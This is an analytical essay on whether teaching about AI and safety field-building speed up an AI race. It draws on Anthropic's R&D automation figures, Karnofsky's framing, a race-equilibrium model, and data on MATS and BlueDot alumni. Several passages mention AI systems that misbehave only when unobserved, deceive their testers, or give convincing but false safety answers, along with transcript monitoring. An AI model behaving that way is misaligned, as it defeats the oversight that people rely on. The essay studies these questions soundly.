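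To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grades. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes, because many of the tasks an AI system leads may never have been delaying the research.

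METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, again with great uncertainty. In informal polls, employees said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

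Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. If he is right, a rival might gain more from a few leaked methods than from a whole year's graduates.

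Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They roughly estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% needed.

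That comparison is less reassuring than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, which would put the true return below 9%, but they expect the return to rise as models improve. They have almost no direct evidence on how AI ability affects research effort, which matters most. METR's estimate suggests that a feedback loop below the threshold can still double the pace of progress.

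### Whether extra trainees now matter less

Companies can increasingly pay for coding agents instead of hiring people to do research work. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from near zero in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, that would come to about $150,000, enough to pay another engineer in much of the world. A graduate who writes routine code competes with these agents, and so adds less to progress than they would have in 2022.

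Automation can also make some people more valuable. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck inside Anthropic once Claude was writing so much of the code. If a change takes eight days to write and two to review, a second reviewer who halves the review time shortens the project by a tenth. If agents reduce the writing time to almost nothing and review still takes two days, the same reviewer shortens the project by about half.

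The second reviewer has to notice mistakes that the agents missed, though, and beginners rarely can. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The agents take the low-hanging fruit and leave people the improvements that are harder to reach. Beginners have traditionally learned on the easy ones. Another introductory course therefore probably adds less to frontier progress than it used to, while another highly skilled researcher may add more.

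Timing also matters. In May 2026, Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. A student who starts a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030. If Clark is right, human researchers will probably no longer set the pace by then. Others expect slower change. In an August 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median skilled general forecaster 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges the existing evidence insufficient to forecast how the automation of AI research will develop.

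Safety work can be automated too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which an AI system receives the code and data behind a paper and must rerun everything to confirm the findings. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the test's ceiling fifteen months later. AI systems can therefore do part of what Harvard's students practised when they reproduced safety results.

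There are still reasons to expect human trainees to stay valuable for longer in safety. Some safety research needs more expertise and less compute than capabilities work. Anthropic devoted only about 6% of its research compute to safety in a sample week in July. It considers that figure conservative because it counted work as capabilities work when the work served both purposes equally. If labour had a weight of two thirds in some area of safety research, 10% more people would raise research effort there by 6% or 7%, about twice as much as in the earlier example. Those people would need jobs and enough computing power to test their ideas, but not a frontier-sized training run for each idea.

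Safety results are also often hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as whether a program runs faster. No comparable test shows whether a model has hidden aims. The feedback experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe suggests that an automated safety researcher might produce a convincing but false answer. People who can spot such errors will be useful as long as AI can't be trusted to do so.

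Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents suggests that few people do this work now. 凤凰网 reports that automated systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and pass the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers. More reviewers could read more of the rest. If Clark's forecast is right, a four-year degree will supply them too late, but a course of a few months for experienced engineers might train them in time.

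## How learning that AI is powerful can feed a race

People can speed up AI development without knowing how a neural network works. An investor who hears that AI will transform the economy can fund another data centre, and a minister who hears the same can decide that the country needs its own frontier laboratory.

In 2023 Karnofsky described how teaching people about AI can feed a race even when the teacher wants to lower the risk. Someone might try to convince a friend that AI could become enormously powerful within their lifetimes and that building it in a hurry could be dangerous. The friend won't worry about the danger until he believes in the power, so the conversation starts with the power, which is also much easier to grasp. He may come away believing that AI will be powerful without yet understanding why haste is dangerous, and so want his own side to build it first.

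Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this in several significant cases. He didn't say which, so outsiders can't judge how often it happens. He worried most about national security officials, because he thought their culture was obsessed with staying ahead of other countries and less interested in dangers that all countries share.

### Caution and competition

The friend now thinks in terms of what *How to make the best of the most important century?* calls the competition frame. If the main question is who leads, it makes sense to speed up the laboratories of a trusted country or company, and often to treat rivals as adversaries. The caution frame leads to nearly opposite advice, such as discouraging investors from pouring money into AI, asking laboratories to think harder before publishing, and building trust between the major powers, perhaps through an AI version of the Pugwash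 conferences on reducing the risk of war.

The caution frame is based on Karnofsky's ranking of how the arrival of very advanced AI could go. He ranked AI systems with goals of their own as the worst outcome. Slightly better, but still bad, is a struggle in which rival countries use self-copying AI to outgrow one another. In the good outcomes, countries negotiate or put off irreversible steps, but a race leaves little time for this.

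He expected most people to choose competition anyway. Helping the good side beat the bad side is more exciting than avoiding a disaster in which nobody wins, and people are too sure which side is good. Racing also pays well. And fear of a rival is more familiar than fear of a misaligned AI, which sounds like something from a film.

Still, competing isn't necessarily a mistake. Karnofsky gave serious weight to both frames and was unsure which mattered more. Much depends on how hard alignment is, and experts disagree about that. In an informal survey he cited, sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%. Someone in the first group could learn about both the power and the dangers of AI and reasonably decide that the main question is who builds powerful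 AI first. Even a cautious person might want one country to hurry now so that it has a large enough lead to slow down later.

*Against racing to AGI* defines an actor as racing if it makes its decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI before others. Such an actor avoids rules that would slow its own work and tries to slow its competitors. One of the usual assumptions behind racing is that somebody else is already racing or soon will be. A lecturer can teach that assumption in one sentence by describing AI as a new arms race, although Rendall and colleagues did not think China was yet determined to race to superintelligence.

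### Messages that mislead on their own

Karnofsky was nervous about telling people only that powerful AI matters a great deal and may arrive soon, and about telling them that AI is dangerous without explaining how. A listener who hears that AI is dangerous may infer that it is powerful, and still conclude that his side needs it. A vague idea of the danger can also lead to false relief. Suppose developers train their systems to behave well, but the systems learn to misbehave only where nobody will notice. Worrying incidents would become rarer, and people may decide that the problem is solved.

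The messages he wanted to spread are harder to misuse. The most important is that a misaligned AI could turn against the people who built it, which removes much of the reason to build it first. He also wanted to spread the messages that an AI system might deceive its testers, that developers should have to show a system is safe before they release it, and that alignment research deserves prestige. He wanted audiences to understand these points well enough to defend them in a detailed argument.

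This is a lot to expect from a public talk. A teacher can explain in ten minutes that AI is powerful, but most audiences will need much longer to see how a system could come to deceive its makers. One reader complained that Karnofsky's essay kept referring people to five or ten others for its main concepts. The engineer who finished the ML Safety Course still had no concrete idea of how a catastrophe would happen after many hours of teaching.

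Karnofsky considered whether efforts to raise awareness had done more harm than good by attracting investment to AI, and he concluded that they had not. He compared the real world with an imagined one without those efforts, in which almost nobody worried about the major risks. That world might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived, but he thought it would be worse on balance. He still took the possible harm seriously enough to be careful about how he discussed AI. His series on advanced AI covered misalignment before the question of how soon the technology might come, and he accepted invitations to talk about it but didn't seek them out.

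### Whether early warnings helped to create the AI companies

If Karnofsky's story is common, we would expect some people who heard early warnings about AI to have gone on to build it. Critics of the warnings usually cite DeepMind and OpenAI as examples, and sometimes Anthropic.

*Diary of a Doomer* points out that AI safety existed as a subject before any of the companies now racing to build AI. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* gives a first-hand chronology in which interest in the risk was already growing among prominent people in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded. This order of events counts against the view that the companies made up the danger as advertising, but it doesn't show that the warnings inspired the companies.

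Jaan Tallinn, who helped to start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, has described personally approaching Demis Hassabis's company DeepMind, among others, because he thought they should know the argument for AI safety. DeepMind already existed by then, so his warning did not prompt its founding.

Donors who feared advanced AI helped pay for a company that later set off a commercial race. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Karnofsky helped run, granted $30 million to OpenAI. The notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* list whether he regretted the grant among the interview's topics. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* treats OpenAI as part of a growing field of safety organisations in those years, and names Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk as key funders of that field.

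Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has gone further. *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, a post from April 2023, quotes his opinion that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the danger, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman is hardly a neutral witness, since the remark credits a fierce opponent of AGI development with unintentionally advancing it. Others who commented on the post found part of the story plausible. One thought OpenAI owed something to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and recalled that the online forum LessWrong had influenced Shane Legg of DeepMind, but couldn't remember the details.

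Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and made safety the company's declared purpose, so fear of AI clearly affected what they set up. But they were already building frontier models at OpenAI, so warnings about AI don't explain why they were working on it then. The warnings may explain why there are two companies instead of one, which matters in a race.

In posts from January 2021, collected in Issawiki's *Unintended consequences of AI safety advocacy argument against AI safety*, the physicist Michael Nielsen wrote that all the talk of AI risk had clearly made the danger greater. Safety arguments seemed to have helped draw many of the most capable people he knew into trying to build AGI. He thought this had probably sped up progress towards AGI while doing little to make the systems safer. Alexander Berger, a colleague of Karnofsky's, took Nielsen to mean that concern about the risk had helped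 create DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger didn't endorse the view, but he thought people who worried about AI had paid too little attention to it.

Nielsen's evidence came from people he knew who worked on AI, so it left out anyone whom Bostrom had frightened out of the field. Nielsen also credited *Superintelligence* only "in part" for their interest, and a gifted programmer whom the book drew to AI in 2014 might well have come two years later for some other reason. Still, his claim about what interested these researchers is more than speculation, because he knew them.

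The "Toxoplasma" post suggests that progress in AI also spreads talk of doom, so that each feeds the other, like the parasite in the title passing back and forth between cats and rodents. Engineers who hear that AI could end the world may find the problem irresistible, and investors may see an enormous opportunity. New systems then make the warnings more newsworthy. Yudkowsky had been writing about doom for years, but he got an article in *Time* and a TED talk only after major advances. The post offers seven pieces of evidence, but several of them only describe what people "might decide" on hearing about doom. Its author was confident of the individual facts and less sure that they added up to a useful theory.

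Several people who replied thought the race would have happened anyway. One argued that if AGI is possible, market forces will eventually produce it, and the only choice was whether anyone would give a warning first. Another accepted that Yudkowsky might have helped bring about OpenAI but doubted that OpenAI had been pivotal. A third asked what the alternative was, since a problem can't be solved if nobody mentions it.

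The market argument is strong for the period after ChatGPT. Timelines Wiki dates the race between companies to ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which brought in Microsoft and Google. Their directors could see that a product with millions of users was valuable without any warnings from philosophers. But OpenAI made ChatGPT, so if the warnings helped to create OpenAI, they also contributed to the release that drew in the other companies. The market argument then becomes a claim about how much later some other company would have released something similar.

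Nobody can determine the length of that delay from the historical record. A founder may sincerely say that a book changed his life and still be wrong about what he would have done without it. Even with a good estimate of the delay, we wouldn't know what kind of company would have led instead. It might have cared less about safety, or it might have had no close rival and so no need to rush. The record supports the conclusion that early warnings influenced some of the people and money behind the frontier companies, but it can't show that the warnings raised the risk overall.

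What happened in 2014 is a poor guide to what another course would do now. The idea that AGI might be achievable was new to most investors then, so persuading a few of them could make a difference. Investors in 2026 already act on that idea, so hearing it from a lecturer is less likely to change what they do.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much risk an AI race creates when every team behaves rationally. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

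A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's perfectly safe AI would be as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ is how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When μ is large, teams differ so much in ability that skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

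The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. This is easiest to follow when every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the best team is ahead of the next by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore has no reason to try as long as

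$$s - \Delta \le (1-e)\,s, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake it. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e* (Δ/*e*), or 1 if the lead is larger than *e*.

With a lead of 0.4 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. It would prefer a safety level of 0.7, but then the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.3. The runner-up would prefer that nearly 30% chance of success to losing, which gets it nothing. If enmity were only 0.5, the leader could keep a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%.

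Armstrong and colleagues averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have. For μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

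More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. In this example, the average gap between them falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team without this information has to choose its precautions for the average case. Once it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has a reason to take fewer precautions.

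The information in the model is about who is ahead. All the teams already know exactly how likely a disaster is at each level of safety, and the model doesn't include the public, so it doesn't prove that teaching people about AI is dangerous. Developers can learn where they stand from a ranking of the leading companies' AI models or an intelligence briefing on how many months behind a rival country is, but not from a lesson on checking a chatbot's references.

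Education could change other parts of the model, though. Teaching people that AI is powerful but not that it is dangerous can add a team, as in Karnofsky's story, and lessons about a hostile rival can raise enmity. Teaching the danger can lower the risk, as a small extension of the model shows. A team that believes AI is harmless would spend nothing on safety, because precautions would only slow it down. If two such teams race, disaster is certain. If one of them learns about the danger, the risk falls to 71% under full enmity and public information (μ is still 2). The ignorant team wins half the time and causes a disaster, and otherwise the informed team wins with as much safety as its lead allows. If both teams learn about the danger, the risk falls to 42%.

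Suppose the same campaign also persuades three new developers to enter, all well informed. The risk goes back up to 67%, still lower than with two ignorant teams. But if the first two would never have raced without the campaign, it has raised the risk from zero to 67%. Which comparison is right depends on whether the race would have happened anyway. That can't be determined from the model, and the companies' history is inconclusive.

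The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Real companies can change their precautions over time and dislike each other to different degrees, and nobody knows the value of μ. The direction of some of the effects probably carries over: more competitors usually raise the risk, less enmity lowers it, and understanding the danger does not remove the pressure to cut corners.

More knowledge can also help rivals cooperate. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added to the model a pledge by firms to give away a large share of any enormous profits from AI. A firm then loses less if a rival wins, which has the same effect as lower enmity. If all firms pledge half their winnings to causes they value as much as their own profits, enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. With five teams and public information, the risk drops from 67% to 45%.

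In this version of the model, firms have the most to gain from joining the pledge when the competition is most dangerous, and knowing each other's capabilities often makes joining more attractive. A firm that didn't believe in the danger would have little reason to sign, so teaching about risk could help. But a firm with the most powerful AI in the world might be able to ignore its promise. Bova and colleagues mostly wrote "competition" instead of "race" because other researchers had warned that talk of a race could encourage one.

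### Whether understanding could create a taboo

Convincing researchers that AI is dangerous doesn't determine what they do about it, though some writers hope education will stop a race before it starts. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has long argued for more teaching about the danger. His survey *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) calls education the only apparent remedy for researchers who deny the risk, and maintains that an intelligent person can hardly study the best literature and remain unconvinced. But Nielsen's acquaintances were intelligent, and they took the arguments seriously enough to switch to careers building AGI.

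Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey that shares its short title with an earlier work, suggest that education may prevent a race by creating a taboo. They cite Wulfsohn's *Friendly AI as a global public good* (2016), which is about governments and doesn't discuss teaching the public.

Wulfsohn imagined a future in which governments, not companies, lead the development of superintelligence. He used the economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods. Some goods need only one capable provider. For example, a single country could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, and would have a strong incentive to do so. Others need mutual restraint, which requires every country to give up something that would benefit it individually. Wulfsohn put the technical problem of making AI safe in the first group, as long as there is no race, and the problem of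 persuading governments not to seize the benefits of superintelligence for themselves in the second.

Wulfsohn's example of successful restraint is the taboo on using nuclear weapons. No country has used one in war since 1945, even against enemies that had none, when it might have brought a military advantage. He thought the taboo arose partly because governments shared an understanding of how serious nuclear war would be. He suggested that a similar taboo might be possible, perhaps with the help of a treaty, if all the powers trying to develop superintelligence understood its possible effects equally well.

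That is a much more limited claim than "education may prevent a race". Wulfsohn's conclusion is also close to Karnofsky's story. He wrote that political leaders who learn of superintelligence's huge potential may instinctively try to capture its power, and will expect their rivals to try too. He thought understanding could prevent a race or feed one, but Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy took up only the hopeful possibility.

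The nuclear comparison has other weaknesses. The taboo covers using nuclear weapons, not having them, and nine countries have them today. Wulfsohn noted that stopping the spread of these weapons is difficult because many governments have strong reasons to want a deterrent. An AI taboo would face a similar difficulty because it would have to stop developers from building a superintelligent system, which might escape control as soon as it was started. A nuclear explosion is also impossible to hide, whereas a government could keep a training run secret for months.

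The nuclear taboo may also be less robust than it looks. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which put AI models through simulated nuclear crises, raises the possibility of survivorship bias: historians can study only crises that ended without nuclear use, so a few lucky escapes would look the same as a strong taboo. The paper also suggests that people's aversion to nuclear weapons may rest partly on images of Hiroshima. There are no such images for the loss of control of an AI system, and a lesson on reward hacking can't produce the same horror.

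Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. If they are right, teaching leaders how a race would harm their own countries could be enough, even if it doesn't horrify them. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents a model in which, when the winner gains a large advantage, the players go ahead however large the shared catastrophe would be. Ordinary investment theory advises waiting when a mistake would be costly and impossible to undo, but the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting.

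Both arguments are about what leaders think they would lose by coming second. A course that described superintelligence as a prize for the first country to reach it would make that loss look larger. If leaders learned instead that even the winner might lose control of the system, coming first would look less attractive, as Karnofsky hoped.

Few people would have to learn this. A taboo of Wulfsohn's kind depends on the governments that could build superintelligence, and teaching a million schoolchildren would affect those governments only slowly, through elections and changing attitudes. A week's course for the officials who advise the American and Chinese leaders might do more. But American officials who understood the danger would still have reason to race if they thought their Chinese counterparts did not, so each group would need to know that the other had taken the course.

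## Whether training produces safety researchers or builders of stronger AI

Field-building means recruiting and training people for AI safety and governance, and creating the organisations they need. It is the kind of AI education most directly aimed at preventing a catastrophe. If even field-building programmes mostly supplied engineers to frontier companies, it would be hard to believe that ordinary computer science courses lower the risk.

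### From a first course to a job

Field-building aims to bring people into AI safety work in roughly three stages. Newcomers begin with an introductory course, often online, on how advanced AI could go wrong and what people are doing about it. Those who want to continue spend a few months on research with an experienced mentor. They then apply for jobs at safety non-profits, government institutes, universities or the safety teams of AI companies. A university course such as Harvard's can replace the introductory course and some of the research.

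Introductory courses are cheap to expand. BlueDot Impact has a staff of seven and has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. 80,000 Hours is a careers advice non-profit that does field-building itself and recommends it as a career, so it isn't a neutral source.

Mentored research is harder to expand because it needs mentors. MATS, a research fellowship, has about 100 mentors for each group of about 120 fellows. Around 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, or 18 for every place. Fellows work for 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or remotely, and MATS gives each a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing power.

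Getting a job afterwards is also difficult. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that hiring had become so selective that it shut out promising candidates. It also found that automation was making this worse by raising the level of skill people need to be useful. 80,000 Hours reports that hundreds of people apply for some safety jobs, but few have the right skills, and those few tend to get several offers. The field can therefore have both too many beginners and too few experienced people.

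If powerful AI is close, it matters how quickly people new to AI safety start doing useful work. In response to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one reader guessed that about half the people who start in AI safety over the next year will never catch up with AI systems' research ability. Another person replied that newcomers, including some university students, often do useful work within a year.

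### How many people work on safety

80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand in 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed count, puts the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and the other 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy.

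The count is a careful guess. Its author listed all the safety organisations they knew of, looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and estimated each organisation's staff by intuition. Readers soon found mistakes. One organisation was listed twice, and Google DeepMind's safety team probably had more than 40 members, not 30. The count also leaves out people who work on safety only some of the time. One reader noticed that the estimates for past years always went up when the author revised them, and worked out that the true number of technical researchers might be 50% to 100% higher than the latest estimate, or 900 to 1,200 instead of 600.

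The growth rate is even less certain. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* finds that the number of technical safety researchers grew by 21% a year, while a commenter thought capabilities research was growing by 30% to 40%. If both trends lasted five years, safety research would grow 2.6-fold and capabilities research about 4.5-fold. But the 21% figure is probably too low, because the author assumed that every organisation had always had as many staff as it has now. The analysis therefore counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded, which makes the early field look too big and its later growth too slow. Comparing the separate 2022 and 2025 estimates gives 26% a year for technical research, although some of that increase comes from a more complete list.

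No comparable count of capabilities researchers seems to exist. The discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes a figure of 10,000, but it is openly made up to illustrate an argument. As a rough guess, if three leading American developers had 5,000 employees each and a third of those did capabilities research, there would be 5,000 capabilities researchers in total, or about eight for every technical safety researcher. Including Chinese companies and university laboratories would raise that ratio, and a more complete count of safety researchers would lower it.

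### What drew people into the field

Coefficient Giving has tried to find out whether field-building works, but it has a large stake in the answer. Its field-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and its grantees include MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours. Nearly all the figures on effectiveness come from the programmes themselves or from Coefficient Giving, their main funder.

In 2020 and 2023 the team surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff of safety and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. One question asked them to name the four most important influences on their career path, without offering a list to choose from. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives the results for the 329 people in the 2023 survey, including these:

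| Influence | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| MATS | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 2% |

Many of the university groups belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. Formal teaching ranked low, well below student groups and blog posts. But MATS ran its first programme only in the winter of 2021–22, so few people could have named it.

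The team found many of its respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, and respondents knew who was asking. The essay's author acknowledges both problems and warns that the answers mostly describe influences from 2020 to 2022. More fundamentally, the survey covered only people who had already entered the field or were close to it. If a student group sent one member into safety research and nine to capabilities teams at frontier companies, the survey might record the safety researcher's praise for the group but would probably never reach the other nine. The results are good evidence that field-building helped many people enter the field, but they can't show how it affected everyone else.

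The essay adds some individual stories, which its author admits are partly cherry-picked. They are still useful because several people describe what they might have done otherwise. Neel Nanda, who now does safety research at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to stop looking for certainty and try some safety work, and he did three internships in a year. He thought one of them was fairly useless in terms of impact, but by the end he could see safety research as a real career.

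Nielsen complained that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had helped draw gifted people into building AGI, but Marius Hobbhahn, who was given the book in his first week at university in 2015, went on to study machine learning in order to work on safety. He joined MATS in 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. He says Apollo would not exist without MATS.

### What alumni do afterwards

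The best outcome figures come from a 2024 MATS survey of people who had taken part in the program between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or in "control", which means keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. Another 29% did alignment research independently, and only one person (1.4%) worked on capabilities.

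Those 72 people were 46% of the alumni, so about 85 others did not answer. If none of those 85 worked on alignment, the true share would be 36% instead of 78%. That is an extreme assumption, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. The 29% who worked independently are also hard to classify. Some had grants and promising projects, while one had been applying for safety jobs for years and was beginning to doubt it was worthwhile.

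The capabilities figure depends on a few individuals. MATS first published 7%, then corrected it after finding that two of the five people concerned had not finished the programme in the relevant period. Two more had answered too late to be in the main data, and including them would give 4.1%. MATS also published what the remaining three did. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which trains new models on huge amounts of data, and another combined pretraining with alignment at the same company. The third worked on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which does not sound like capabilities work.

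In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a commenter who calls MATS graduates "our alumni" reports a newer ratio of eight graduates working in safety for every one in capabilities. The 2024 survey would suggest more than 50 to 1. The commenter doesn't explain how MATS obtained the newer ratio, but it comes from data that followed alumni over time, and it is less convenient for MATS to publish.

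According to a MATS recruitment notice, the program has had 446 fellows, and about 80% of alumni now work in AI safety or security. With eight alumni in safety for every one in capabilities, that would mean roughly 360 people in safety and 45 in capabilities. By the earlier arithmetic, 45 extra researchers of average ability would make each new level of frontier AI arrive about half a day sooner. But MATS fellows are probably more able than average, since only one applicant in 18 gets in.

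MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025, but the results don't help much. The 123 respondents chose to take part, no response rate is available, and the analysis is inconsistent. According to the text, 50% to 80% or more of respondents are at safety organisations, but the table, which covers 106 of them, works out at 95% at safety organisations and 81% at frontier laboratories. At least three-quarters would have to be in both groups, so the table can't show how many people went into capabilities work. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact.

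An 80,000 Hours article reports that nearly 1,000 of the 7,000 people BlueDot has reached now have full-time jobs in AI safety. But the same article puts the whole field at just over a thousand people in 2025. The two figures most likely use different definitions or dates, since otherwise almost everyone in AI safety would have taken a BlueDot course. 80,000 Hours does not say how many of the 7,000 went into capabilities work.

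### What they would have done otherwise

Knowing where graduates work isn't enough to measure a course's effect, because some would have got there anyway. For BlueDot, 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people about 10% more likely to join the field, which would be equivalent to nearly 100 extra careers. At 2%, there would be fewer than 20.

MATS came closer to measuring this by asking alumni about particular achievements, although its published results don't include a general question about what they would have done without the programme. Of those with a publication to report, 78% said it "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" is a very weak answer. Of those who had got past the first round of a job application, only 8% said MATS had contributed nothing. One person would probably not have gone into technical research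 without the programme, and wasn't sure that the change was for the better. Another might have become a better engineer by staying in an ordinary machine learning job.

In 2023 MATS argued that most of its participants would have worked in AI anyway. The typical participant was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. If MATS is right, it bears little responsibility for what an alumnus adds to a capabilities team, and an alumnus who goes into safety might otherwise have worked on capabilities. The argument works well for a doctoral student in machine learning but less well for a physicist, or for someone like Nanda, who was about to go into finance.

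MATS directs tens of millions of dollars a year to research, but in a job advertisement, *Impact Analyst*, it calls its understanding of its own impact "more qualitative than it should be". To measure its impact better, MATS, which has 18 applicants for every place, could choose by lottery among candidates it finds equally good, and five years later compare the careers of those who got in with those who didn't.

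### Why some trainees move to capabilities

There may soon be far more trainees than safety jobs. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate from two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that programmes will train about 2,000 safety research fellows in 2026. If there are 600 technical safety researchers and their number grows by 21% a year, the field adds about 126 posts a year, or about 250 if the workforce is really twice as large. Not all 2,000 fellows will look for work at once, since some will return to a degree or an existing job and others will take a second fellowship, but most can't expect a new post in technical safety research soon.

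Frontier companies want many of the same skills and can pay much more, sometimes millions of dollars. Alumni who answered the 2025 MATS survey most often said the programme had improved their research or technical skills and strengthened their CV, both of which would help them get a job on a capabilities team. When MATS reviewed an extension of its programme in 2024, it found that most participants were aiming for a job at a frontier laboratory, though it found no clear case of anyone who had planned this and succeeded.

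MATS tries to discourage people who mainly want a career in AI. In 2023 it advertised mostly through AI safety communities, paid far less than a typical participant could earn in an industry internship, and required applicants to already know the basic arguments about AI risk. It also thought the benefit of one more safety researcher outweighed the harm of several more capabilities researchers, so it could tolerate a few participants going into capabilities work. These measures probably select for good intentions, but they can't stop someone from moving into capabilities work later, when their grant has run out and a company offers them a job.

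People in the field also disagree about whether a safety job at a frontier company is a success. MATS counts it as one, since alumni on company safety teams generally described their work as alignment or control. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one reader suggested judging programmes by the incentives their graduates will face. On this view, a programme does harm if it mostly sends people to places that reward them for making AI more powerful. Company safety teams are a borderline case because their members can study the newest models and object to a risky release from inside, but their salaries depend on the company's success.

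### Safety research that makes AI more useful
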